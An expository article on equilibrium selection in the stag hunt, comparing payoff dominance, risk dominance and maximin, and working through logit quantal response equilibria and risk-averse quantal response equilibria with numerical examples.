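# Quantal response and risk-averse equilibria in coordination games such as the stag hunt

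## The stag hunt and two ways to choose between its equilibria

In the stag hunt, two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, between a joint venture that has a high payoff only if both take part and a safer action that needs no partner. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, which describes hunters who could catch a stag if they all kept to their posts, but would each run off after a passing hare.

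Economists use the stag hunt to model larger problems. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, list bank runs, currency attacks and technologies that need a minimum number of users. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, add team work in which one person's effort is wasted unless enough colleagues also contribute. In all of these cases, everybody would like the venture to succeed but has a reason to stay out if the others might.

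Perfect rationality does not determine the outcome of a stag hunt, because two players who each choose the best reply to the other may both hunt the stag or both hunt hares. Game theorists call the problem of predicting the outcome equilibrium selection. Some models of it drop the assumption of perfect choice. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose the better action more often than the worse one, but not always. Other models assume that players dislike risk. The vocabulary for comparing the results comes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, whose 1988 book on equilibrium selection compared two criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance.

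### The game and its equilibria

Four numbers describe a symmetric stag hunt. The table gives them in general form and for two examples, the hare-3 game and the hare-2 game, which differ only in what a hare is worth.

| A player's choice | The other's choice | General payoff | Hare-3 game | Hare-2 game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag | Stag | R | 4 | 4 |
| Stag | Hare | S | 0 | 0 |
| Hare | Stag | T | 3 | 2 |
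| Hare | Hare | P | 3 | 2 |

In a stag hunt, R > T, so the best reply to stag is stag, and P > S, so the best reply to hare is hare. Since R > P, both players would rather share a stag than each have a hare.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Both players hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Each is also strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse. Theorists have proposed many refinements of Nash equilibrium to rule out implausible equilibria, but van Damme and Carlsson point out that strict equilibria survive all the established ones, so these refinements cannot choose between stag and hare.

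There is a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing at random with fixed probabilities, and its expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. In the hare-3 game, if both players choose stag with probability 3/4, stag has an expected payoff of 3/4 × 4 = 3, the same as hare, so neither player can gain by changing their probabilities. This equilibrium is not a very appealing prediction, because if the value of a hare falls from 3 to 2, the probability of hunting stag falls to 1/2, although stag has become relatively more attractive. It is also fragile, because the slightest extra confidence in the other player makes stag strictly better. The equilibrium probability is still useful as the level of confidence above which stag is the better choice.

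### The threshold belief and the basin of stag

Suppose a player thinks the other will choose stag with probability p. Stag then has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and hare has pT + (1 − p)P. The two are equal when

p(R − T) = (1 − p)(P − S),

and solving for p gives

threshold belief = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

Stag is the better choice above the threshold belief, and hare is the better choice below it. In the formula, R − T is what a player loses by hunting hare when the other hunts stag, and P − S is what a player loses by hunting stag when the other hunts hare. In the hare-3 game these losses are 1 and 3, so the threshold belief is 3/4. In the hare-2 game both losses are 2, so the threshold is 1/2.

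The basin of stag is one minus the threshold belief. Dal Bó and colleagues define it as the highest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still a best choice. It is 1/4 in the hare-3 game and 1/2 in the hare-2 game. When the basin is large, stag is a sensible choice even for a player who seriously doubts that the other will choose it.

### Payoff dominance, risk dominance and maximin

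One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. Joint stag payoff-dominates joint hare in every stag hunt, since R is larger than P.

Harsanyi and Selten's definition of risk dominance, as van Damme sets it out in *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), multiplies together the two players' losses from deviating alone from an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game both players have the same losses, so the products are (R − T)² for joint stag and (P − S)² for joint hare. Stag has the larger product exactly when R − T > P − S, which is equivalent to (R + S)/2 > (T + P)/2. The two sides of this last inequality are the expected payoffs of stag and hare against an opponent who is equally likely to play either. In symmetric two-action games the product test is therefore a 50-50 test, and stag passes it when its basin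 is larger than one half.

In the hare-3 game, the products are 1 for stag and 9 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant. Against a 50-50 opponent, stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hare 3. In the hare-2 game, both products are 4, so neither action is risk-dominant.

The product matters when the players have different stakes. Suppose one player has the hare-3 payoffs, while for the other a hare is worth only 1. The first and second players lose 1 and 3 respectively by leaving joint stag, and 3 and 1 by leaving joint hare. Both products are 3, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. The 50-50 test, which looks at one player at a time, selects hare for the first player and stag for the second.

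Harsanyi and Selten also derived the criterion from axioms. In each game, exactly one of three results must hold: one equilibrium dominates, the other does, or neither does. Neither may dominate in a symmetric game where the players prefer different equilibria. Making an equilibrium more attractive to a player must never count against it. The most restrictive axiom is best-reply invariance, which requires the same result for any two games with the same best replies.

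A small change to the hare-3 game shows that payoff dominance violates this last axiom. Give each player a bonus of 2 whenever the other player chooses hare. Players can't influence their own bonus, so the threshold belief is still 3/4 and every best reply is the same as before. But joint hare now gives each player 5 and joint stag gives 4, so the payoff-dominant equilibrium switches from stag to hare. Anyone who thinks that players respond only to the consequences of their own choices should find this troubling. A defender of payoff dominance will answer that what is good for both players together matters too.

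The maximin action is the one whose worst possible payoff is highest, so finding it takes no probabilities. In both running examples it is hare. Maximin and risk dominance can pick different actions, as in a game that *Playing It Safe* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2023) uses for another purpose. Stag pays 16 against stag and 0 against hare, while hare pays 7 against stag and 8 against hare. Hare is the maximin action because its worst payoff is 7, compared with 0 for stag. But stag is risk-dominant, because its expected payoff against an opponent equally likely to play either action is 8, compared with 7.5 for hare.

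Published work often confuses risk dominance with maximin. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions (2010)* describes the risk-dominant solution as the one with the best worst-case payoff, which is the maximin solution. *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory* uses a stag hunt in which stag pays 6 or 0 and hare pays 5 or 1, and calls hare "risk-dominant" because its minimum payoff is larger. But against an opponent who is equally likely to play stag or hare, both actions have an expected payoff of 3, so neither is risk-dominant.

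Despite its name, risk dominance concerns uncertainty about what the other player will do and does not assume that anyone dislikes gambling. A player who applies the 50-50 test in the hare-2 game treats a sure 2 and an even chance of 4 or 0 as equally good, as a risk-neutral player would. Adding risk aversion can change which equilibrium is risk-dominant. If the players in Pease and Whitmeyer's game value money by its square root, stag is worth 2 against a 50-50 opponent and hare about 2.74, so hare becomes risk-dominant.

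### The case for payoff dominance

The argument for payoff dominance is that both players can see that hunting the stag together is better for each of them, and each knows the other can see it, so two intelligent people should not settle for less. Van Damme and Carlsson trace a version of this argument to Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the players could talk, they would persuade each other to hunt the stag, and since both know this, they can reach the same conclusion without talking. In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance wherever the two conflict.

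Van Damme and Carlsson object that selecting equilibria by payoff dominance nearly amounts to assuming collective rationality, when the task was to explain it from individual decisions. They also give the example of a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger, with whom you cannot communicate, accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium and is better for both of you, yet many people would hesitate, and with reason, since the threshold belief is 9/10. Payoff dominance also doesn't depend on how bad a failed hunt would be. Dal Bó and colleagues compare two games in which joint stag pays 1 and joint hare pays 0, but a lone stag hunter loses 1 in the first game and 100 in the second. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the same in both, but the threshold belief rises from 1/3 to about 98%.

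Robert Aumann objected to the step about talking. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) describes Aumann's example, in which each player gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who secretly intends to hunt hares still wants the other to hunt the stag, because that gives the hare hunter 8 instead of 7. So everyone will promise to hunt the stag, whatever they mean to do, and the promise carries no information.

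Joseph Farrell noted that Aumann's argument is compelling if a player decides what to do before sending the message, but much less clear if the message comes first, because a player who expects to be believed then does best by keeping the promise. The argument also requires a hare hunter's payoff to depend on the other player's choice. In the hare-3 and hare-2 games it doesn't, so a hare hunter gains nothing by lying. Still, the argument persuaded Harsanyi, one of the two people it was aimed at. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) gave up payoff dominance and kept only risk dominance as the way to choose among equilibria.

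### The case for risk dominance

A player who has no idea what the other will do should choose the action that is best across the widest range of beliefs. In the hare-3 game, hare is the best choice if the probability that the other player chooses stag is at most 3/4, and stag is best otherwise.

Harsanyi and Selten made this idea more precise. They imagined an outside observer who knows that the players expect one of the two equilibria but not how confident each player is that the other will hunt the stag. The observer treats every degree of confidence from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In the hare-3 game a player hunts the stag only if that confidence is above 3/4, so the observer predicts stag with probability 1/4. If the players then adopt this prediction about each other, the best reply for both is hare, and their expectations settle on joint hare.

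The weak point is the assumption that all degrees of confidence are equally likely, which van Damme and Carlsson call somewhat ad hoc. They prefer to derive the doubt from noisy information about the payoffs. Suppose the stag yields 4 or 0 as before, but each hunter has only a slightly inaccurate estimate of what a hare is worth, with errors independent of the other's. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 will take the hare whatever the other does. A hunter whose estimate is just below 4 thinks there is about an even chance that the other's estimate is higher and that the other will therefore take the hare. That makes the stag worth about 2 at most, so this hunter also takes the hare. The same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates until it stops at 2, where an even chance that the other hunts the stag makes the stag as good as the hare. A parallel argument starts from worthless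 hares and works upward to 2. So the hunters go for the stag when a hare is worth less than 2 and for the hare when it is worth more, which is the risk-dominant choice in each case. This result holds however small the errors are.

The argument is impressive, but it depends on the kind of noise. In the version above, both hunters estimate the same quantity, so their information is correlated. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider a case closer to Rousseau's story, where each hunter independently has a small chance of meeting an unusually tempting hare. If an ordinary hare is worth 3, a hunter who has not met a tempting one can still hunt the stag as long as the other's chance of meeting one is at most 1/4, because the stag's expected payoff is then at least 3. Joint hare hunting also remains an equilibrium, so this kind of noise does not select between the stag and hare equilibria.

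The two routes to risk dominance can also give different answers when there are more than two players. For example, three hunters might all have to cooperate to catch a stag worth 4 to each of them, while a hare is worth 1.4. Under Harsanyi and Selten's procedure, each hunter expects each of the others to join with probability 0.65, so hunting the stag has an expected payoff of 1.69 and they hunt it. If they instead have noisy estimates of a common hare value, they switch to hares when that value is above 4/3, so they take the hares.

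### What bounded rationality changes

The noisy-estimate argument requires the hunters to follow a long chain of thoughts about each other's thoughts. Van Damme and Carlsson acknowledge that Rousseau described hunters who reasoned far less and gave no thought even to the next day.

In the models that follow Rousseau in this respect, bounded rationality can mean noisy choice, limited learning, or both. A noisy chooser may have a perfectly accurate view of the other player and still sometimes take the worse action, especially when the two payoffs are close. A limited learner relies on a handful of past encounters or copies actions that seemed to work well, without working out what the other player will do. In some models, players respond to what they remember and also occasionally make mistakes.

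If the other player's choices are noisy enough, they fall outside the basin of stag and hare becomes the better choice. Suppose the other player intends to hunt the stag but sometimes takes the hare by mistake. In the hare-2 game, stag is still worth choosing if this happens at most half the time. In the hare-3 game, hare is the better choice if it happens more than a quarter of the time.

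## Logit quantal response equilibrium: noisy choice with correct beliefs

The calculation above takes the other player's mistakes as given. But the other player faces the same decision and must also allow for mistakes, so a full model has to work out both players' choices together. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) does this with statistical models of how people choose from a short list of options, such as routes to work. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player chooses noisily but knows exactly how often the other will choose each action, mistakes included.

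### Two ways to derive the logit rule

The idea of noisy choice comes from psychologists who asked people which of two lights was brighter. People rarely made mistakes when the difference was large and came close to guessing when it was small. A simple explanation is that people perceive each light's brightness with a random error and pick the one that seems brighter.

Now replace brightness with expected payoff. Let Δ be the expected payoff of stag minus that of hare. A hunter perceives the payoff of stag with an added shock ε_S/λ and that of hare with an added shock ε_H/λ. The two ε's are independent draws from the same distribution, and λ is the precision, so a large λ makes the shocks small. Stag looks better when

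ε_H − ε_S < λΔ.

The algebra is the same whether a shock is a miscalculation or something real that the payoff table leaves out, such as a hunter wanting venison more than usual that day.

Each distribution of shocks gives its own choice rule. The logit rule comes from the extreme value distribution, in which a shock is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Suppose the shock to stag is s. Then stag looks better if the shock to hare is below s + λΔ, which has probability exp(−e^(−s) e^(−λΔ)). To average over s, multiply by its density, e^(−s) exp(−e^(−s)), and integrate. With t = e^(−s), the integral becomes

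P(stag) = ∫ exp(−t(1 + e^(−λΔ))) dt = 1/(1 + e^(−λΔ)),

where t runs from 0 to infinity. When stag and hare have equal expected payoffs, the hunter takes each half the time. At λ = 1, a hunter for whom stag is better by 1 takes it 73% of the time, and one for whom it is better by 3 takes it 95% of the time. With more than two actions, the probability of each is proportional to e raised to λ times its expected payoff.

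The second derivation has no shocks. Suppose the hunter chooses the probability q of hunting the stag so as to maximise

qΔ + (1/λ) × [−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)].

The first term is the expected gain over always taking the hare. The bracket is the entropy of the choice, which measures how random it is: 0 if the hunter is certain to do one thing, and ln 2, or about 0.69, at 50-50. Setting the derivative to zero gives

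Δ = (1/λ) ln(q/(1 − q)),

and solving for q gives the logit rule again. The second derivative is negative everywhere, so this is the only maximum. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) uses this version as its definition: a QRE is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player's payoff includes the entropy term.

This version usefully limits the expected payoff lost to noise to at most 0.69/λ, because the hunter could always take the better action for certain and get no entropy. The two derivations describe different hunters, one who misjudges payoffs and one for whom being decisive takes effort. Both lead to the same choice rule, so data on choices from a single game cannot distinguish them.

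### The equilibrium as a fixed point

Suppose each hunter believes that the other will choose stag with probability p. In the hare-3 game, stag is then better than hare by 4p − 3. The logit rule turns this belief into a probability of choosing stag, and in a QRE the two probabilities are equal:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(4p − 3))).

A solution always exists because the right-hand side is continuous in p and stays strictly between 0 and 1, so its graph must cross the line where the two sides are equal. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has a QRE.

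The requirement that beliefs be correct makes the effect of noise much larger. With λ = 0.5, a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare expects a payoff 1 lower from stag, and so chooses it with probability 0.38. A partner who foresees this chooses stag with probability 0.32, and a hunter who foresees that chooses it with probability 0.30. If this reasoning continues, the probability settles at about 0.28. The definition assumes that beliefs are correct without requiring players to go through these steps. Whether they would learn to hold correct beliefs is a question for models of repeated play.

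### Solving the two games

Such equations rarely have a formula for p, but this one is easy to turn round:

λ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (4p − 3).

Each value of p then gives the precision at which it is an equilibrium. For the hare-2 game the denominator is 4p − 2. The solutions at five levels of precision are:

| Precision λ | Hare-3: curve from random choice | Hare-3: other solutions | Hare-2: all solutions |
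| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | none | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | none | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.06 | none | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | none | 0.02, 0.50, 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.000006 | 0.87, 0.97 | 0.0003, 0.50, 0.9997 |

In the hare-3 game, the curve that starts at random choice goes to joint hare. The probability of stag drops below one half as soon as λ rises above 0, so the curve would have to cross one half again to reach stag. A logit chooser takes stag exactly half the time only if λ is 0 or stag and hare have the same expected payoff. Against a partner who hunts the stag half the time, hare has the higher expected payoff because it is risk-dominant. The curve therefore stays below one half for every positive λ, and the only Nash equilibrium it can approach there is joint hare.

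The same reasoning rules out every probability from one half to the threshold belief of 3/4, because a hunter would then choose the worse action at least as often as the better one. Above 3/4, stag is the better action, and equilibria exist only if the players are precise enough. The first appears at λ of about 3.6, with a stag probability of about 0.92, and splits in two as λ rises further. The upper equilibrium approaches 1 and the lower one approaches 3/4, the mixed Nash equilibrium. The lower one is unstable because players who expect slightly more stag hunting than at that equilibrium respond with even more.

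Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, plot the noise as an S-shaped curve and the payoffs as a straight line, and the equilibria are the points where the two cross. More noise flattens the curve until only one crossing is left. In their two-player example, stag pays 1.2 or 0.2 and hare always pays 0.6. They write that the last crossing could lie below one half, so that the good equilibrium, stag, vanishes. I think this is a slip for that game. Stag is the better choice there whenever the partner plays stag with probability above 0.4, which includes a 50-50 partner, so the last crossing lies above one half and the hare equilibrium vanishes. Noise removes the equilibrium with the smaller basin, which is stag in the hare-3 game but need not be in others.

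In the hare-2 game the two actions are equally good against a 50-50 partner, so choosing stag with probability one half is an equilibrium at every precision λ. It is the only equilibrium up to λ = 1. Above that there are two more, one on each side, which move towards joint hare and joint stag as λ rises. The curve that starts at random choice therefore stays at one half and leads to the mixed equilibrium, but it branches at λ = 1, where there is no basis for choosing one branch over another. Small changes in the hare's payoff have a large effect at this point. The probability of stag at λ = 1 is 0.50 when the hare is worth 2, but 0.25 when it is worth 2.1 and 0.75 when it is worth 1.9.

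### Following the curve

McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost every game, the curve that starts at random choice leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears, called the limiting logit equilibrium. The hare-2 game is an exception. Zhang's *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games* (2016) extended the result from logit to a general class of noisy choice rules. In symmetric two-action games, all of these rules select the risk-dominant equilibrium, because the argument about one half requires only that players choose the better action more often.

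However, the definition of QRE does not require players to be on this curve. At λ = 5 the hare-3 game has three equilibria, with stag probabilities of almost 0, 0.83 and 0.99. QRE selects one of them only if we add the rule of starting at random choice and following the curve.

The usual defence of this rule is that players begin with little understanding of the game and become more precise with practice. Zhang (2012) offers some support in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, noting that estimates of λ usually rise during an experiment. But the rule is a guess about where players start, and two hunters who have successfully hunted stag together for years, with a precision of 5, have no reason to leave the equilibrium at 0.99.

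### Where the curve and risk dominance part ways

Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, showed that the limiting logit equilibrium need not be the risk-dominant one when the two players have different payoffs. An earlier paper by Theodore Turocy had claimed that it always is.

Whether the logit curve agrees with risk dominance depends on the size of each player's stakes, meaning the loss from deviating alone from joint stag plus the loss from deviating alone from joint hare. They agree if the stakes are equal. Suppose that a stag is worth 4 to both hunters but their hares have different values. The two stag probabilities add up to 1 at random choice. They can add up to 1 again at a positive precision only if one hunter's preference for stag is exactly as strong as the other's preference for hare, which happens only if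 the two hare values add up to 4. Risk dominance also switches at that point, so the curve ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Now let the stakes differ. For the first hunter, a stag is worth 4 and a hare 2.6. For the second, a stag is worth 1 and a hare 0.3. A lone stag hunter gets nothing. Joint stag is better for both, and it is also risk-dominant, since the products of the losses are 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98 for stag and 2.6 × 0.3 = 0.78 for hare. Yet the logit curve ends at joint hare:

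| Precision λ | First hunter's stag probability | Second hunter's stag probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The first hunter faces larger payoff differences, so this hunter's choices respond to them sooner. Against a partner who is still choosing almost at random, the first hunter prefers the hare, while the second slightly prefers the stag. By the time the second hunter is precise enough for this preference to matter, the first is hunting the stag less than 30% of the time, and the hare has become the better choice for both. In Zhang's calculation for a second hunter of this kind, the switch from stag to hare comes at a first-hunter hare value of about 2.40 in these units, whereas risk dominance switches at 2.8.

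The logit switching point has no exact formula, but Zhang and Hofbauer found one for a different kind of noise, which replaces the entropy in the second derivation with ln q + ln(1 − q). The curve then leads to the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots of the two players' losses from leaving it. In the example, this sum is √1.4 + √0.7 = 2.02 for stag and √2.6 + √0.3 = 2.16 for hare, so the curve again leads to hare. The switch is at a hare value of about 2.41, almost the same as under logit. Zhang compared six kinds of noise, including normally distributed shocks, and found that the choice made little difference.

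Risk dominance depends only on the product of the two players' losses, ab, while the square-root rule also depends on their total, since (√a + √b)² = a + b + 2√(ab). This gives more weight to the player with more to lose. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) derives a selection rule for this kind of noise in a wider set of pure coordination games, but not a comparable rule for logit.

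This weight on stakes is hard to defend on theoretical grounds. In standard game theory, the units of a player's payoffs are arbitrary, so multiplying all of one player's payoffs by 4 changes nothing. But if the second hunter's payoffs are multiplied by 4, making stag worth 4 and hare 1.2, the logit curve ends at stag, while risk dominance gives the same answer as before. The dependence on stakes may be a strength if payoffs are sums of money and people are more attentive when more money is at stake, but that is a psychological claim that needs evidence.

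The selection also depends on how one lists the actions. Suppose hunting stag yields 4 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise, while a hare is worth 1.5, so the curve ends at stag. Now split hares into brown and grey, both still worth 1.5. The payoffs are the same, but the logit rule treats the two kinds of hare as separate actions, so a player choosing at random hunts stag a third of the time instead of half. Against such a partner, stag has an expected payoff of only 1.33, and the curve ends at hare.

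Zhang proved a stronger result for symmetric two-player games, that adding a single action that is always worse than some existing one can make the curve end at any strict symmetric equilibrium. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) treats this sensitivity to added actions as an advantage of the model. It describes a coordination game that pays $1.80 for agreeing on the good outcome and $0.90 for agreeing on the bad one. The logit curve correctly predicts the effect of adding a second outside option to this game, and Nash equilibrium does not. People may well be swayed by irrelevant options, but anyone who uses the limiting logit equilibrium to predict behaviour outside the laboratory has to decide what counts as one action, and the prediction can depend on that decision.

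### Can QRE fail a test?

QRE often fits experimental data far better than Nash equilibrium does. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, examined how strongly this good fit supports QRE. They proved that if the researcher can choose any distribution for the shocks, QRE can fit any behaviour in any single game, as long as every action has positive probability. This remains true if the shocks to different actions must be independent or must be identically distributed, but not if they must be both.

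The trick is easy to reproduce in the hare-3 game. Suppose 60% of players hunt the stag. Stag then has an expected payoff of 2.4 and hare pays 3, so most players are choosing the worse action, which no logit equilibrium allows. But suppose that players always judge hare's payoff correctly, while the shock to stag is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1.5 with probability 0.4. The average shock is zero, as the theory requires. Stag appears to pay 3.4 in 60% of cases and 0.9 in the rest, so exactly 60% of players hunt it. This perfect fit explains nothing, because the shock was chosen to produce it.

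Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, answered by putting conditions on the choice rule itself. In a regular QRE:

- every action has a positive probability;
- probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs;
- raising an action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability;
- an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability than one with a lower expected payoff.

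The last condition excludes the rigged example. Independent and identically distributed shocks satisfy all four conditions as long as they can take any value, so logit is a regular QRE. The conditions can be quite restrictive. In a version of matching pennies studied by Goeree and colleagues, one player wants to match and the other to mismatch, and one of the two matches pays 9 instead of 1. Only a sixth of all possible pairs of choice probabilities in this game are consistent with any regular QRE.

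The critique matters for stag hunts, although Goeree and colleagues' 2018 primer calls it irrelevant in practice because nearly everyone who applies QRE assumes independent and identically distributed shocks. In the hare-3 game, regular QRE excludes stag shares above one half and up to three quarters, but logit with a freely chosen λ can match any other share. In the hare-2 game, it can match every share, and λ is about 1.16 whether 80% or 20% of players hunt the stag. Haile and colleagues warned that logit may rule out little in symmetric games with two actions.

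They concluded that researchers should test QRE by comparing games while holding the distribution of shocks fixed, not that QRE is wrong. This works well with two stag hunts. If 28% of players hunt the stag in the hare-3 game, λ must be about 0.5. At that precision the only equilibrium of the hare-2 game is 50%, so a share of 80% there would refute logit QRE with a fixed precision. A researcher who estimates a new λ for each game cannot run this test.

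### Payoff units and precision

Holding λ fixed across games is also a problem because the logit rule depends on λ times the payoff difference. Doubling every payoff in the hare-3 game has the same effect as doubling λ. At λ = 0.5, this doubling lowers the stag share on the curve from 0.28 to 0.06, although the threshold belief is still 3/4. Counting the payoffs in cents instead of dollars would multiply the payoff difference by 100, so λ would have to be divided by 100 to keep the prediction the same.

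Within a game, this dependence is desirable, because players should make mistakes less often when they lose more by them. It is less plausible across games. Goeree and colleagues observe that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in one about hundreds of dollars. They suggest a power rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to its expected payoff raised to the power λ, so that multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

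The power rule has the opposite weakness, because its predictions change when a constant is added to every payoff. With λ = 1 in the hare-3 game, it gives an equilibrium in which players hunt the stag a quarter of the time. If everyone also receives a show-up fee of 10 that counts toward their payoffs, the share rises to 48%. Under the logit rule, the same fee makes no difference. A researcher therefore has to choose which of two irrelevant changes, rescaling payoffs or adding a constant, the model should ignore, and laboratory tests of payoff scale bear on that choice.

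The precision λ may not carry over from one game to another, even when their payoffs are similar. Goeree and colleagues use λ = 0.4 for experiments on a prisoner's dilemma and a battle of the sexes, and come close to the observed behaviour in both. In the second, the model predicts that about 40% of choices will be the less favoured action, and 37% were. But they see no general reason to expect the same with other subjects and payments. The evidence that Haile and colleagues collected is mostly unfavourable. One study explained behaviour across versions of a single game with one distribution of shocks, but a formal test on auctions rejected a fixed distribution, and a comparison of several games found that such a distribution predicted poorly.

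For a new stag hunt, predicting the direction of play is much safer than predicting how many players will hunt stag. If the players have the same payoffs and start out choosing nearly at random, the model predicts drift towards the risk-dominant action at any precision. The predicted share still hunting stag along the way depends on λ. In the hare-3 game, it is 28% when λ is 0.5 and 6% when λ is 1.

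## Equilibria of risk-averse players

Players in the logit model choose noisily but still judge each action by its average payoff, so in the hare-2 game they value an even chance of 4 or 0 the same as a certain 2. Many people would prefer the certain 2, especially if the alternative depends on somebody else's decision. Equilibrium models of strategic risk aversion include this preference by assuming that players dislike payoffs that vary with what the opponent does.

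### What an uncertain partner is worth

The entropic risk measure turns an uncertain payoff X into the sure amount that a player finds equally good:

V(X) = −(1/τ) ln E[e^(−τX)].

E is the average over the possible payoffs and τ is the risk-aversion parameter. When τ is positive, the exponential gives bad outcomes extra weight. V approaches the average as τ approaches 0 and falls toward the worst possible payoff as τ grows without limit. A negative τ puts V above the average and describes a player who enjoys risk. Operations researchers usually write the measure as a loss, with the opposite sign.

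In the hare-2 game, suppose the partner hunts the stag with probability p. The stag is as good as the hare when

p e^(−4τ) + (1 − p) = e^(−2τ),

which gives

threshold belief = (1 − e^(−2τ)) / (1 − e^(−4τ)) = 1/(1 + e^(−2τ)).

The last step works because 1 − e^(−4τ) = (1 − e^(−2τ))(1 + e^(−2τ)). In the hare-3 game, the same calculation gives (1 − e^(−3τ)) / (1 − e^(−4τ)).

| Risk aversion τ | Value of an even chance of 4 or 0 | Threshold, hare-2 game | Threshold, hare-3 game |
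| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

In the hare-2 game, risk-neutral players are indifferent between stag and hare when their partner is equally likely to choose either, so any risk aversion makes hare risk-dominant. Risk aversion also shifts the comparison toward hare in every stag hunt where a lone stag hunter gets no more than a hare hunter whose partner hunts the stag. In these games, the loss from hunting the stag alone lies lower in the range of payoffs than the loss from deserting a joint hunt, and exponential utility magnifies differences between low payoffs.

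Adding a show-up fee to every payoff leaves these thresholds unchanged. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling τ, so a value of τ, like a value of λ, can be interpreted only if the units of payoff are given.

### The imagined adversary

The same measure has a second reading, which mathematicians call its dual. The player imagines an adversary who can change the partner's behaviour for the worse but must pay for each change. If the partner really hunts the stag with probability p and the adversary moves this to q, then

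V(X) = the minimum over q of [ average payoff under q + (1/τ) KL(q, p) ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With two actions it equals q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is zero when q = p.

If the partner hunts the stag half the time and the player has τ = 0.5, the adversary does best by multiplying the odds of stag by e^(−4τ), or about 0.135, which lowers the probability to 0.12. Hunting the stag then yields 0.48 on average, and the adversary's penalty adds 0.66, for the total of 1.13 shown in the table. A larger τ lowers the penalty for the same change in probability, and *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) accordingly describes τ as controlling how constrained the adversary is.

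The divergence is infinite if the adversary uses an action that the partner never takes. So if the partner is certain to hunt the stag, the adversary cannot deviate, and the stag is worth 4 at every finite τ. Joint stag is therefore still an equilibrium for players who maximise exactly, however risk-averse they are. Risk aversion shrinks its basin of attraction, but eliminating the equilibrium requires noise.

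Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, object that the player gets no protection against actions outside the equilibrium. This objection is weaker when choice is noisy, because every action then has some chance of being played.

*Downside Risk-Aware Equilibria for Strategic Decision-Making* (2025) reviews several other equilibrium concepts that measure risk by the variance of the reward. This penalizes rewards above the average as much as rewards below it. Suppose a hunter subtracts a third of the variance from the average, and the partner hunts the stag three times in four. A stag worth 4 then has a value of 3 − 1 = 2. A stag worth 10 has a value of 7.5 − 6.25 = 1.25, so the hunter gives up on the stag because it has become bigger. This can't happen with the entropic measure because it is a convex risk measure, and by definition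 these never give a lower value to a payoff that is at least as good in every case.

### Adding noise: the RQE

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi combined this kind of risk aversion with noisy choice in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024), published at a conference in 2025 under a different title. In their risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE), each player's strategy maximises a risk-adjusted value plus a reward for randomness, given the other players' strategies. The reward can be the entropy term in the second derivation of the logit rule, for example. When τ is 0, an RQE is an ordinary quantal response equilibrium.

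Risk aversion can enter in two ways. Under action-dependent risk aversion, the player applies the risk measure to each action separately and then chooses noisily between the actions based on these values. Under aggregate risk aversion, the player averages payoffs over their own mixed strategy before applying the risk measure. In the hare-2 game, a hunter who tosses a fair coin between stag and hare expects 3 against a stag hunter and 1 against a hare hunter, a narrower spread than the 4 and 0 from always hunting stag. The hunter benefits from this hedging only under aggregate risk aversion.

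The action-dependent case is easy to solve. The logit equation for the hare-2 game becomes

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(V(p) − 2))), where V(p) = −(1/τ) ln(1 − p + p e^(−4τ)).

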